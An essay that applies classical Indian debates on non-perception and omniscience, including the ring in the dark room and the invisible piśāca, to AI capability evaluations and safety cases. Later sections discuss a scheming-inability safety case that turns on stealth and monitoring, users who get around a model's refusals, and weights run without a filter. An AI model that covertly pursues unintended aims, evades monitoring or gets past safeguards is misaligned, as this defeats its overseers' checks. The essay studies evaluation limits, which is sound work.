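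Dharmakīrti made the condition strict by allowing people to conclude that a thing is absent only if they would inevitably have perceived it had it been there. If it is by nature beyond perception, or if the circumstances for perceiving it are incomplete, people who fail to perceive it do not know that it exists, but they cannot conclude that it is absent. In his standard example, there is no jar in a certain place because nobody perceives one there, although the conditions for perceiving a jar are fulfilled. His teacher Īśvarasena, whose works are lost, is said to have treated non-perception as simply not perceiving, and to have counted it as a means of knowledge in its own right. So at least one Buddhist seems to have held a view close to Kumārila's before Dharmakīrti replaced it.

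Sharma concludes that the principle of fit non-perception was originally Buddhist and that Pārthasārathi brought it into the Bhāṭṭa school as a concession. Part of his evidence is that Śālikanātha, who attacked the Bhāṭṭas in the ninth century, does not use their later terms for it. Pārthasārathi uses those terms and presents the principle as if the school had always held it. He takes Śabara's phrase about the absence of the means of knowledge to mean that they fail to reveal a thing even though everything else needed to reveal it is present.

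Sharma may well be right that the Bhāṭṭas borrowed from the Buddhists, but he dates the change too late. Uṃveka, Kumārila's earliest surviving commentator, already wrote of failing to perceive a perceptible thing. Beaulieu places him around 710, more than three centuries before Pārthasārathi. Uṃveka could have taken the idea from Dharmakīrti, who came before him, or from Nyāya, where Vātsyāyana's conditional had been available for two hundred years.

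The claim that non-perception is a separate means of knowledge is also older than Kumārila. *Negation in Indian Philosophy* notes that Praśastapāda, of the Vaiśeṣika school of natural philosophy, had already rejected it in the early sixth century. According to Kumārila's commentators, he took it from an earlier writer whom Śabara cites. Kumārila defended the claim and built a theory around it, and his followers restricted it to things the searcher could have perceived. Dharmakīrti had by then given this restriction its strictest form. Pārthasārathi extended the restriction to memory and explained how it works together with non-perception. Nārāyaṇa's definition then stated which causes have to be present and which do not.

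### The ring in the dark room

Nārāyaṇa uses the example of a man who has dropped his ring in a dark room to explain what happens when people are unsure or mistaken about fitness. The man feels for the ring on the floor with both hands and does not find it. Because he is searching by touch, he doesn't need light, but his hands must reach every part of the floor.

If he doubts that he has touched the whole floor, he must also doubt that the ring is absent, because it may be lying in a corner he missed. He can say only that he has not found it.

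Now suppose he has missed the corner where the ring is lying but believes he has touched the whole floor. He confidently concludes that there is no ring on it. He is mistaken about how much of the floor he has covered, although his sense of touch worked properly and he did not in fact feel a ring.

Nārāyaṇa generalizes from these cases that people who are in doubt about fitness will be in doubt about the absence, and people who are mistaken about fitness can be mistaken about the absence. A searcher who wants to check a negative conclusion should therefore re-examine the search. Thinking harder about the failure to find anything will not help, since the man who missed the corner and a man who searched everywhere both failed to find a ring.

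The rule also gives the Bhāṭṭas a reply to a Nyāya argument reported in *Logic Behind Non-Acceptance of Anupalabdhi as a Pramana by the Naiyayikas*. People are sometimes wrong that something is absent, and Nyāya philosophers hold that an error must come from a defect in whatever produced it. A sense organ can be defective, but a mere failure to apprehend has nothing in it that could be. They conclude that the senses must produce knowledge of absence, and that this knowledge is therefore a kind of perception. The ring example shows that the error can have another source. The man's hands are working properly, and he is wrong because he has a false belief about where they have been.

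Fitness also helps answer Gaṅgeśa's objection that Pārthasārathi cannot explain why Caitra pauses before saying that Maitra was not in the house. If people have to be aware that their search was fit, the pause makes sense. Caitra may be asking himself whether he went into all the rooms and whether he would have noticed Maitra in a crowd. People asked about a king or a tiger don't need to pause, because it is obvious that they would remember one.

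Fitness also depends on what the search is for. A glance at a floor is enough to establish that there is no pot on it, but not that there is no needle. Nārāyaṇa says that to learn that a subtle object is absent, people have to make an effort to direct their eyes so that they could see it if it were there. The effort is meant to make the search fit. He describes this in terms of rays that travel from the eye to the object, but the point does not depend on that theory of vision.

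Nārāyaṇa thinks the absence of thorns is a real feature of the ground, so he also avoids Śālikanātha's odd result that there is no such absence until someone has looked. The thorns were missing all along, and looking carefully puts the walker in a position to know it.

### What the searcher has to be aware of

Pārthasārathi used the ring example before Nārāyaṇa did, but as an objection to his own theory. The Bhāṭṭas avoided the regress by holding that non-perception works simply by occurring, whether or not anyone is aware of it. The ring example seems to refute this.

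As Sharma presents the objection, the man in the dark room has touched the whole floor but is not sure that he has. A fit non-perception has therefore occurred. If its occurrence were enough, he would know that the ring is not there, yet he is still in doubt. A man who has missed a corner without realising it has had no fit non-perception, but he confidently concludes that the ring is absent. In both cases, what the man concludes depends on what he believes about his search, not on whether it was fit. The objector infers that fit non-perception works only when people know of it, which brings back the regress.

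Pārthasārathi replies that fit non-perception has two components. The fitness has an effect only if the searcher is aware of it, while the non-perception has its effect just by occurring. The man who touched the whole floor is still in doubt because he is not aware that his search was fit, and the man who missed a corner is wrong because he believes his search was fit when it was not. Neither has to learn, through a further non-perception, that he failed to feel a ring. Nārāyaṇa adopts this division, saying that the searcher must first understand that all the other causes are in place, and that the non-perception then makes the absence known.

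This is a good reply for the pot, because open eyes, light and attention are positive things, and people can know that they are present without knowing of any absence. It is less convincing for the ring. To know that he has touched the whole floor, the man has to know that he has left no part untouched, which looks like knowledge of an absence. If he can learn this only through another fit non-perception, he also has to know that his search for untouched parts was fit, and the regress starts again.

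A Bhāṭṭa could answer that the man can learn it in a positive way. He might work across the room from the door in overlapping strips, and then remember touching each strip and reaching the far wall. But he still has to assume that the strips make up the whole floor, with no alcove that he passed in the dark. At some point he has to rely on what he already knows about the room. This does not make his conclusion unreasonable, but it means that fitness rests on background knowledge that the search did not supply.

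Sharma objects instead that if people must be aware that the conditions of perception are complete before they can know of an absence, the process should be called inference. He sees no logical difference between the later Bhāṭṭa view and the Buddhist one, and he regards Pārthasārathi's division as an attempt to stay loyal to Kumārila. He can cite a later Bhāṭṭa, Gāgābhaṭṭa, who described non-perception as a separate means of knowledge but admitted that he saw no real difference between it, postulation and inference.

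Inference still differs in requiring awareness of its mark, whereas on Pārthasārathi's account the searcher has to be aware of the fitness but not of the non-perception. This seems right for someone who glances at a bare floor and knows at once that there is no pot on it. It seems less natural for someone who has felt around in the dark for ten minutes, since that person is well aware of not having found the ring. The Bhāṭṭa has to say that this awareness accompanies the knowledge that the ring is absent without helping to produce it. By accepting that people must be aware of fitness, he has already given up much of what made his theory different from inference.

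### A thorough search that the searcher cannot show to be thorough

Suppose a man has touched the whole floor, the ring is not there, and he cannot show that his search was complete. Whether he knows the ring is absent depends partly on whether he cannot convince himself or cannot convince others.

If he cannot convince himself, then on Pārthasārathi's account he does not know. This is plausible, because someone who is still wondering whether the ring is in the corner does not yet believe that it is gone. It also means that a search can be good enough to have found a thing, had it been there, and the searcher may still not know that it is absent.

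The case is harder if he is sure but could not say why. Perhaps he swept the floor with his hands while thinking about something else, and has the impression that he covered all of it. The man who missed a corner has the same impression, and differs from him only in where his hands went. Pārthasārathi requires the searcher to be aware of the fitness, but his reply about the ring does not settle whether a correct impression is enough. Kumārila's general policy of trusting cognitions as they appear suggests that it is, at least until the searcher has a reason to doubt it. If so, the man who covered the whole floor knows the ring is absent, but he could lose this knowledge as soon as someone asks whether he checked behind the door.

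A third man might miss a corner but believe he has searched the whole room. He concludes that the ring isn't there, and he is right only by luck, because it rolled out before he began. His search was not fit, and he would have reached the same conclusion if the ring had been in the corner he missed. Confidence and a true conclusion don't make up for a search that was not fit.

A thorough searcher who has convinced himself that the ring is absent may know this even if he cannot convince others, who did not feel the floor themselves. Udayana describes someone who reports searching a temple very carefully for a man without finding him, and a hearer who infers that the man was not there. As Beaulieu explains, Udayana offers this as a case in which people learn of an absence indirectly, from a failure of apprehension that they know about. The hearer has to rely on the speaker's word that the search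 was careful. If the speaker had said only "I did not find him", the hearer could not have ruled out that he had only looked in at the door.

The Bhāṭṭa claim that non-perception works without anyone being aware of it therefore applies, at most, to the person who searched. Everyone else needs to hear that the search failed and have some reason to think it was fit. None of these philosophers had AI in mind, but readers of a developer's safety report are in the position of Udayana's hearer.

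## Objects that cannot be perceived and the dispute over omniscience

Dharmakīrti held that if a thing is by nature beyond people's senses, and not just hidden by something like darkness, their failure to perceive it shows only that they do not know it exists. This limit became important in the dispute over whether anyone could know everything. The Mīmāṃsā side denied that any person had this ability, partly because nobody had ever observed it.

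### The jar and the invisible spirit

Kamalaśīla explains in the *Tattvasangraha* that failing to perceive a thing justifies denying it only if the thing is not remote in place, time or nature. A far-off mountain is remote in place, and a king who died long ago is remote in time. The stock example of something remote in nature is the *piśāca*, a kind of demon that people in India believed to be invisible.

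Suppose someone looks round a small, well-lit room and sees neither a jar nor a *piśāca*. They can conclude that there is no jar, because they would have seen one, but not that there is no *piśāca*, because the room would look the same with one in it. The *piśāca*'s remoteness depends on who is looking, since another *piśāca* might see it.

Śākyabuddhi, an early commentator on Dharmakīrti, explains that failing to perceive a spirit still has a practical consequence, because it leaves people with no ground for treating the spirit as existent (translated in Steinkellner, *Sakyabuddhis Commentary On Pramanavarttika I 3 And Its Vrtti*). People who do not perceive a jar that would be in plain view if it were there also lack that ground, but they have a positive ground for treating the jar as non-existent as well. Dharmakīrti makes the same distinction in a passage that Steinkellner (2018) quotes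 in Sanskrit in *Miszellen zur erkenntnistheoretisch-logischen Schule des Buddhismus XII*.

An objector in Śākyabuddhi's text asks how people can call imperceptible things non-existent while they are in doubt about them. Śākyabuddhi answers that they do so only with respect to what they know, not to how things are. A thing that nobody perceives serves nobody's purposes, so people may regard it as if it did not exist. A householder who sees no spirit has no reason to leave out food for one, but he has not proved that his house is free of them.

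### Kumārila's case against an omniscient person

Buddhists held that the Buddha knew everything, which gave people a reason to trust his teaching about how to live. Kumārila held that only the Veda reveals religious duty (*dharma*), so he wanted to rule out any human being with independent knowledge of it. He cared less about other subjects, and asked who would deny that a person might know everything else. Śāntarakṣita reports the Mīmāṃsā case and answers it near the end of his compendium of 3,646 verses, which Jha (1937), in *Tattvasangraha [with commentary]*, translates along with Kamalaśīla's explanations. Set out in full, the argument runs:

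1. If there were an omniscient person, one of the five ordinary means of knowledge would reveal him.
2. None of them does.
3. So there is no omniscient person.

Most of the Mīmāṃsā discussion in *Tattva Sangraha Vol 2*, in Jha's translation, supports the second premise. A person cannot perceive other people's minds, or even their own future thoughts. A Buddhist might say that mystics perceive the omniscient person, but the two sides also disagree about whether mystics have such perception.

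The Mīmāṃsaka (a follower of Mīmāṃsā) argues that inference cannot establish that an omniscient person exists either. The Buddhists recognised three kinds of mark from which people can infer something. The first, non-apprehension, proves only absence. The second is an effect, but people can infer a cause from its effect only after they have perceived the two together, and nobody has perceived an omniscient person together with anything. The third is a property that belongs to the thing's own nature, and nobody can observe this property in a person whose omniscience they cannot observe. The Mīmāṃsaka adds that any such argument has to start from a property of something. If the property belongs to an existing omniscient person, the argument assumes its conclusion. If only non-existent things have the property, the argument proves the opposite, and if both existing and non-existent things have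 it, the argument proves nothing.

The Mīmāṃsaka argues that testimony does not reveal an omniscient person either, because the people who vouch for one are not omniscient themselves. According to a verse that Jha translates, anyone who accepts their baseless word might as well accept his own. The Mīmāṃsaka then argues that similarity and postulation also do not reveal an omniscient person.

These arguments are strong, but they undermine the first premise. If perception never reaches other minds, people would fail to perceive an omniscient person whether or not he existed. Inference from effects would also fail either way if an observer could never learn which effects are his. So if the Mīmāṃsaka is right about why nobody finds an omniscient person, the failure to find one is little evidence that none exists. By the standard of fitness that Kumārila's own followers adopted, the search does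 not count as evidence of absence.

### Whose failure to observe?

Kamalaśīla accepts in the *Tattvasangraha* that non-apprehension can be a proof, and asks the Mīmāṃsaka whose non-apprehension he means. The Buddhist reply then has the following structure:

1. The Mīmāṃsaka appeals either to his own failure to apprehend an omniscient person or to everyone's.
2. His own failure proves nothing unless he would have apprehended such a person, and he would not have.
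3. He cannot establish that everyone has failed unless he knows what is in everyone's mind, in which case he is omniscient himself.
4. So he cannot prove by non-apprehension that there is no omniscient person.

Śāntarakṣita supports the second step with an insulting example. In Jha's translation of verse 3282, he says that if a man could deny an omniscient person just because he has not apprehended one, he could also deny that his own mother was married, since he was not at the wedding. The opponent answers that he can infer the marriage from its effect, which is himself. Kamalaśīla replies, in Jha's version, that women also have sons outside marriage, and notes that Dharmakīrti had used the argument before. Jha replaced some of the words with dots.

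Kamalaśīla also considers searching texts. The Veda does not mention the marriage either, so absence from scripture does not show that a thing does not exist. A reader who fails to find something in one Vedic text also cannot conclude that the Veda never mentions it, because the Veda has many recensions and another may contain it.

*Tattva Sangraha Vol 2* also makes a more formal argument, using the Buddhist rule for inferring one absence from another. A man's failure to apprehend a thing would prove that it does not exist only if his apprehension were the cause of everything that exists, or a class that includes it all. He could learn this only by surveying everything, so Śāntarakṣita asks him, "Why then should you yourself be hostile to your own omniscience?"

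The Mīmāṃsaka can fall back on the principle that failing to apprehend a thing counts as evidence of its absence if the thing is apprehensible. In *Tattva Sangraha Vol 2*, Śāntarakṣita asks how a person who knows all things could be perceptible to someone who does not. An observer might see the man sitting under a tree and hear him answer questions. But to see that he knows everything, the observer would have to compare the man's knowledge with everything there is to know. Śāntarakṣita concludes in verse 3277 (also translated by Jha) that the principle does not apply, because an omniscient person is by nature imperceptible to the Mīmāṃsaka.

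Another way to show that something is absent is to find something incompatible with it. Someone who finds a fire in a place knows that the place is not cold. Similarly, someone who found ignorance in every person would know that nobody was omniscient. Kamalaśīla answers that nobody perceives all people. A person can find ignorance in their own mind, but they cannot perceive what they will know later.

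This leaves the case in which everyone fails to apprehend an omniscient person. In *Tattva Sangraha Vol 2*, Śāntarakṣita says that a person could be certain of this only by knowing the souls of all men. Without that knowledge there is only doubt, as there is about things far away in place or time. Some saintly people may know an omniscient person, and he may be aware of himself. In another chapter that Jha translates, Śāntarakṣita says that even if nobody has yet cognised something, someone may do so "at some time by some means".

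### What the Mīmāṃsā side can still say

The Mīmāṃsaka may object that it is unfair to count the omniscient person among the observers. By "everyone" he meant only people with limited vision, and he can be fairly confident that none of them has seen an omniscient person. Śāntarakṣita answers in *Tattva Sangraha Vol 2* that an illness "does not cease merely because other people do not know of it". He is right, because once the Mīmāṃsaka leaves out the one person who would be in a position to know, agreement among the rest is very weak evidence that no omniscient person exists.

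A more promising rejoinder is that if there were an omniscient person, surely something he did would have shown it. People know of the organ of sight through its effect in this way. Nobody perceives the organ, which in Indian theory is different from the visible eyeball, but people know of it because they see. Śāntarakṣita gives three answers in verses 3303 to 3306. A cause does not always produce its effect, just as fire in red-hot iron produces no smoke. An effect can also occur without anyone else noticing it, as when a man falls in love through his own daydreams. And even if people notice the effect, they may be unable to connect it with a cause they cannot perceive.

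Each of these things does happen, but together they make the claim of omniscience very hard to test. If observers see no sign of the ability, it may be inactive or its effects may be out of sight. If they see something remarkable, they may not recognise its source. Śāntarakṣita can accept this because he argues only that the matter remains in doubt, but it would be a serious weakness in an argument that an omniscient person exists.

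The best Mīmāṃsā reply is that nobody has a reason even to wonder whether an omniscient person exists, because nobody has ever perceived one. In *Tattva Sangraha Vol 2*, the opponent argues that people wonder whether a shape is a post or a man because they have seen both, and can wonder whether there is hot iron in a closed hut because they have come across hot iron before.

Śāntarakṣita replies in verse 3299, in Jha's translation, that on this reasoning the son could be certain that his mother never married. This is a poor reply, because the son has seen other people's weddings and so knows what he is wondering about. A better reply would be that people can form the idea of complete knowledge from partial knowledge, since they have met some people who know more than others. But the rejoinder still has some force. A person who was in serious doubt about everything they could describe but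 not observe would have to worry about a *piśāca* in every room. The Buddhists need some way to distinguish possibilities that deserve attention from those that do not, and it is not enough that nobody has disproved a possibility.

The Mīmāṃsā side also argued against omniscience without relying on the failure to observe it. According to a verse that Kamalaśīla cites in *Tattva Sangraha Vol 2*, people who surpass others do so only in intelligence, memory and strength, which vary slightly. If everyone ever observed falls within a narrow range, it is reasonable to think that nobody is far outside it. A related argument is that a means of knowledge must have revealed the same kinds of things in the past as it does now. The reply to this second argument uses an example from *Tattva Sangraha Vol 2*, the *āmalakī* or Indian gooseberry. The tree's small fruit in the desert does not show that its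 fruit is small everywhere. Kamalaśīla says that particular causes likewise have particular effects, so some unfamiliar cause might enable a means of knowledge to reveal other kinds of things.

The gooseberry also bears on the argument about slight variation, because it shows that a limit may be due to the conditions in which people observed it. But a grower who has seen the tree in many soils and climates still has good reason to believe that none bears fruit the size of a house. How much the Mīmāṃsaka can conclude depends on how varied his observations are and whether they include anyone in the conditions that the Buddhists think produce omniscience, such as long meditation.

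On the main question, though, the Buddhists are right that the Mīmāṃsaka cannot conclude that no omniscient person exists just because no means of knowledge reveals one. This does not prove that anyone is omniscient. *Omniscience and the Rhetoric of Reason*, a study of Śāntarakṣita and Kamalaśīla, has separate chapters on their demonstrations that omniscience is possible and that it is actual.

### The materialist who leaves home

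Udayana answered a similar argument in the third chapter of the *Nyāyakusumāñjali*, his defence of God's existence. His opponent is a Cārvāka materialist, who accepts only perception as a means of knowledge and denies whatever he does not perceive. Udayana says that such a man should never go home once he has left. He no longer perceives his wife and children, so he should conclude that they do not exist and beat his breast in grief.

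Saying that he remembers his family would not help the materialist, since people notice that something is missing only when they have it in mind. Udayana adds that the principle would rule out perception itself. Nobody perceives the organ of sight, so by the materialist's standard it does not exist, and without it he could not see anything.

The obvious solution is to deny only things that one would perceive if they existed. A man on the road would not see his family even if they were safe at home, so not seeing them gives him no reason to grieve. But he would not see God even if God existed, so his argument against God fails too. Udayana uses this restriction to defend God's existence against disproof by non-perception, and Śāntarakṣita uses it to defend an omniscient Buddha. It works equally well for the *piśāca*, because it blocks one way of disproving a thing without giving any reason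 to believe in it.

### "We did not find it" and "no one could find it"

The comparison with AI is again new. Evaluators who report that they did not find a dangerous capability are reporting their own non-apprehension. A developer who wants to release the model needs to know what other people will be able to get from it, including people with tools that do not exist yet. The developer cannot survey all of them, just as the Mīmāṃsaka could not survey all minds. More testers with different methods would improve the evidence, because they might succeed where the first team failed. But if they all miss the capability, the model still has it, just as the patient is still ill.

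A team needs a reason besides its own failed search to say that no one could get the model to do something. The way the model works might provide one. For example, a model that accepts only text cannot read a photographed map, whoever asks it to. This resembles the Mīmāṃsā argument from the limits of human abilities. The gooseberry example is a warning here too, because someone could connect the model to a program that describes photographs in words, and the limit would not hold for the combined system.

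### Searchers who know less than what they search for

*Omniscience and the Rhetoric of Reason* begins with the problem of how a person with limited knowledge could verify that someone else is omniscient. A milder version arises whenever people judge an ability that exceeds their own. A beginner who watches a chess master give up a queen may mistake the move for a blunder. The master conceals nothing and the beginner sees the whole board, but the beginner cannot recognise the skill in the move.

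Weaker judges can still sometimes recognise stronger performers. The beginner can see who won the game, and someone who cannot pick a lock can see that the door is open. Omniscience is an extreme case because no single result would establish it. Many dangerous capabilities are easier to recognise. For example, a model that breaks into a test network leaves evidence that its evaluators can check, even if none of them could have broken in themselves.

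The problem is more serious when evaluators have to judge a method without seeing its result. Suppose a model proposes a way to grow a pathogen. The evaluators cannot safely try it, so experts read the proposal and decide whether it would work. If it differs from every method they know, they may mark it as a mistake when it is an advance. They would then record a failure even though the model had shown the capability.

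Śākyabuddhi's advice about spirits does not help here. He let people regard an imperceptible thing as non-existent because it served no purpose of theirs. A capability that evaluators fail to recognise may serve no purpose of theirs either, but another user of the model may recognise it and put it to use.

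## What it means for a model to lack a capability

People cannot see a capability the way they can see a pot. An idle model that can break into a computer network looks the same as one that cannot, and evaluators can tell them apart only by what they produce. Mīmāṃsā philosophers similarly thought that people see the flame and the charred straw but not fire's power (*śakti*) to burn.

### Powers known from their effects

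Kumārila held that people know of powers by postulation, just as they know that fat Devadatta eats at night. In verses that Jha translates, someone who sees fire burn a thing postulates that fire has the power to burn. Someone who infers from the sun's change of place that it moves postulates that it has the power to move. Kumārila extends this to the powers of all things, since nobody could explain the effects of things without such powers.

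He denied that this is inference. As *Means of Valid Cognition Other Than Verbal Testimony* explains, he thought people can infer one thing from another only if they can observe both, as they can with smoke and fire. Powers are beyond the senses, so nobody has observed a power together with its effect. The Prābhākaras disagreed. According to Keith's *Karma Mimansa*, Prabhākara inferred fire's power to burn from the general relation between causes and effects. Both arguments start from an effect, so if the straw does not burn, neither can be used to determine whether the power is missing.

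*The Theory of Anupalabdhi in Bhatta School of Purvamimamsa* describes how Nārāyaṇa extends non-perception to inferable things and to the other means of knowledge, so his account covers this case too. Applied to powers, the rule would be that a power is absent if a fitting postulation of it does not arise. For example, if someone holds straw against a glowing stone and it does not catch fire, they can conclude that the stone has no power to light straw, but only if the straw was dry.

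Fitness is harder to establish for a power than for an object such as a pot. A person looking for a pot mainly has to check their own situation, such as whether their eyes are open and the lamp is lit. A person looking for a power must also put the thing being tested in circumstances where the power would act. They therefore rely on two conditionals: if the thing had the power, it would produce the effect in those circumstances, and if it produced the effect, they would notice.

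### The owl that sits still

Nārāyaṇa gives the example, which he credits to Manorathamiśra, of an owl that sits still by day even when crows come near. He took its stillness to show that it does not see them, but an owl that saw the crows would have a reason to sit still. He also puts his conclusion in terms of seeing colour. Even movement would not establish that the owl sees colour, since an owl that flew away from every crow might be reacting to a dark shape or a sound.

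A more careful observer would offer the owl something worth moving for, such as a mouse at noon. If the owl took the mouse, that would be strong evidence that it could see by day. If it ignored the mouse, it might be blind by day or have already eaten. Each failure to act is evidence of blindness only to the extent that the observer has reason to think a sighted owl would have acted.

Evaluators can mistake a model's failure on a test for the lack of an ability. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, the use of that ability on a particular occasion. In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a child fails a test of whether she understands that other people can have false beliefs, but only because she did not understand the wording. Similarly, a model that has learned only to continue text may be unable to answer in the format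 a test requires, yet give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that such failures always show a lack of competence.

A model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfil it. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues separate a system's capabilities from its propensities, meaning its tendency to do one thing rather than another. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, usually declined requests for harmful content, but users who got around its refusals showed that it could produce such content.

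*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) conflates what a system will do with what it can do. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and the paper gives a sample argument that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". It supports this by saying that training makes the system refuse forbidden requests in the scenarios that testers tried. Those refusals are evidence about what the system will do, but they do not show that it lacks the ability, and someone who modifies the system could train them away.

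Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that, roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". On this account, the observer of the owl needed to know whether the owl was trying to escape the crows. Likewise, when a model fails a task, evaluators need evidence that it was, in some suitable sense, trying to do it.

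### Three claims of inability

Even when a model is trying, "the model cannot do X" can mean at least three things. As before, let *E* be the set of all the ways someone could get the model to attempt the task. For any set-up *e* in *E*, let *r*(*e*) be the fraction of attempts in which the model succeeds. The three claims are then:

- **Unbounded:** *r*(*e*) is practically zero for every *e* in *E*. The model cannot do X under any elicitation.
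- **Bounded:** *r*(*e*) is below some rate *p* for every *e* that a person could find and run within a stated budget of skill, tools, money and time.
- **Rate:** *r*(*e*) is below *p* for one particular set-up, such as the one the evaluators used.

The unbounded claim implies the bounded one. The bounded claim implies the rate claim if the evaluators' set-up is within the budget. Neither implication holds in reverse. For example, a model might succeed once in ten thousand attempts with the evaluators' prompt but half the time with a prompt that nobody on the team thought of.

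Tests cannot verify the unbounded claim, because evaluators can only try a sample of *E*. Not every reliable success refutes it, either. Harding and Sharadin describe a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer without doing the addition. Similarly, a model that can copy text will produce a working recipe for a weapon if the prompt contains one.

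Harding and Sharadin use such cases against what they take to be the working definition in machine learning, that a model can do X if there are any conditions in which it reliably does X. Further training raises a similar problem, because with enough of it a developer could turn the model into a quite different one with the same design. Anyone who makes the unbounded claim therefore has to exclude set-ups that supply the ability themselves, and it is often unclear which ones do. The claim is most plausible when it follows from how the model is built, as with the text-only model and the photographed map.

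The rate claim is the easiest to test, because evaluators can run the same set-up many times and estimate *r*(*e*). One success does not refute it, but a success rate clearly above *p* does. Any notion of inability needs some minimum rate. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every fragment of text at random. It has some chance of writing any text, including working malware, but nobody would say that it can write malware. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) accordingly treats a task as impossible for a model if its probability of success is below a bound close to zero. It treats a task as one the model can reliably do if that probability is above a much higher threshold, which leaves a wide region in between.

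A model that rarely succeeds at a harmful task can still be dangerous. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model with a one-in-a-thousand success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts, and a 99% chance in five thousand. How much this helps an attacker depends on whether they can tell which attempt succeeded. Someone trying to break into a server finds out immediately. Someone with five thousand protocols for growing a virus, of which five are correct, would have to test them in a laboratory. The same success rate could therefore be tolerable for virus protocols but far too high for server break-ins.

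Most threat models need the bounded claim, because a threat includes an actor, and actors have limited resources. For example, a developer may need to know whether a novice with a few thousand dollars and six months could get the model to guide them through a dangerous procedure. Evaluators can give a test team at least as much skill, money and time as the novice would have. If the team fails, that supports the claim that the novice would fail too, but how strongly depends on how well the team used its resources. A repeatable success within the budget refutes the claim, but a success by a state laboratory with a hundred engineers does not. The claim also needs a date, because it can become false without any change in the model. By next year, the same money may buy better tools, or someone may have published a prompt that works.

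Some threat models have no human attacker. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how people monitor it. Showing that the model lacks either ability is therefore enough. The budget here is what the model would have in use, including its tools and the number of attempts it could make before someone noticed.

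The argument depends on the threat model correctly identifying what the harm requires. If monitoring is lax, a model might need much less stealth than the best humans have. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which reworks DeepMind's case, also leaves open the objection that an AI might use strategies that no human uses. A comparison with human performance could then understate the risk, even if every test was accurate.

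### Curd that is not yet in the milk

All three claims describe a model in its current state, except where *E* includes further training. Kumārila's four kinds of absence distinguish what is absent now from what could never be present. In Jha's translation of the verses, the absence of curd in milk before it forms is prior absence, and the absence of milk in curd after it has turned is destruction. A cow's not being a horse is mutual absence, and a hare's lack of horns is absolute absence.

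Kumārila argues that these absences must be real, since otherwise there would be curd in milk and horns on hares. Kamalaśīla adds that people rely on the differences in daily life. Someone who wants curd gets milk, but someone who wants milk does not look for curd. According to *Karma Mimansa*, Kumārila thought nobody could have the idea of causation without the first two kinds of absence, because curd is an effect only if it was absent from the milk beforehand.

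Applying Kumārila's scheme to software is new, but it shows that a null result can be ambiguous. Neither a hare nor a newborn calf has horns, and someone who examines their skulls more closely still won't learn which animal will grow them without knowing about hares and cattle. Similarly, two models may fail every question in a test of pathogen design, and a week of further training might give the ability to only one of them, but the test result alone does not show which one.

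Kamalaśīla's remark about milk also applies to attackers. Someone who wants a dangerous capability and can't find a model that has it will look for one that could acquire it cheaply. How much this matters depends on who can train the model. If the developer keeps the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on its own servers and lets nobody else train the model, showing prior absence may be enough for now. If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot take them back, and anyone with the means can train them further, so it needs to show that nobody could produce the capability within a realistic budget.

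Definitions can hide this difference. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering the model brings it out, and absent if the model would need explicit training to acquire it. This distinction is sensible for research, but "absent" here includes capabilities that an afternoon of training would add. Mahran points out that if the agent is the bare model, training changes its weights and so produces a different agent. On that view, a claim that the original model lacked a capability remains true even after someone trains its successor to have it. The view is consistent, but such a claim does not rule out harm from the successor.

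Bringing out a capability is also hard to distinguish from adding one, because evaluators use further training to elicit abilities that a model already has. If training on a handful of examples turns constant failure into success on a hard task, the model probably had most of the capability already. If success requires training on the contents of several textbooks, the training probably added the capability. Many cases fall in between, and for a bounded claim, the resources the training requires matter more than which description is right.

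Destruction, another of Kumārila's kinds of absence, corresponds to a developer removing dangerous knowledge from a model that used to have it. Evaluators have an advantage here, because they can check that their test found the knowledge in the earlier version. But unlike milk that has turned to curd, a capability that seems to have gone may only be harder to bring out, and a little training might restore it. Mutual absence, the fact that one thing is not another, applies to a proxy task and the harm it stands for. Because the two are different, a model that fails at the task may still be able to contribute to the harm.

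Absolute absence is the hardest to establish. Kamalaśīla concedes that the hare's lack of horns could count as mutual absence, since the flat head is not a horn, and says that Kumārila follows ordinary usage. This suggests that the observer sees nothing extra that makes the absence absolute. They say "never" because of what they know about hares, and evaluators would need comparable knowledge of how a model is built to say the same about a capability.

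### Where the capability is missing from

Every absence has a locus, and *Negation in Indian Philosophy* notes that Kumārila describes all four kinds of absence as relations. For instance, the hare's head is nonexistent *as* a bearer of horns. When a capability is absent, the locus is the model, but it is less clear what counts as the model than where a floor ends.

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of text fragments and scores every possible next fragment. They treat the software that splits text into fragments, and the procedure that chooses among the scores, as conditions of the test. They regard this division as largely a convention, and think it makes sense to count something as part of the model if evaluators hold it fixed in every test. They also think that software linking many model calls in complex ways may create a new model.

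Sharkey and colleagues define an "AI system" more broadly, to include the instructions that a developer places before the user's message and the databases that the model can search. In their example, a model cannot carry out cyberattacks, but its instructions include the documentation for attack software. The system may then have a dangerous ability that the weights lack. They also count what a system could reach. For example, a system that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web could find a calculator there.

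The locus can also include the users. Harding and Sharadin note that even if a model cannot create malware, inexperienced programmers might be able to create it with the model's help. For example, the model could explain an error message and the programmer could do the rest. Misuse threats depend on what the person and the model can do together, which tests of the model alone can miss.

A finding of inability does not carry over from one locus to another. If the bare model fails, a system with tools may still succeed. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* leaves open an objection, marked as high severity, that tools, memory and accumulated context might add a capacity for stealth that the evaluated model lacked. The inference also fails in the other direction, which is more surprising, since a house with no pots in it has none on its floors.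 A deployed system may fail to produce a recipe for a nerve agent only because a filter blocks the answer, and someone who stole the weights could run the model without that filter. A developer who worries about both customers and thieves therefore has to test two claims separately, one about the deployed system and one about the model inside it.

### The look-up table

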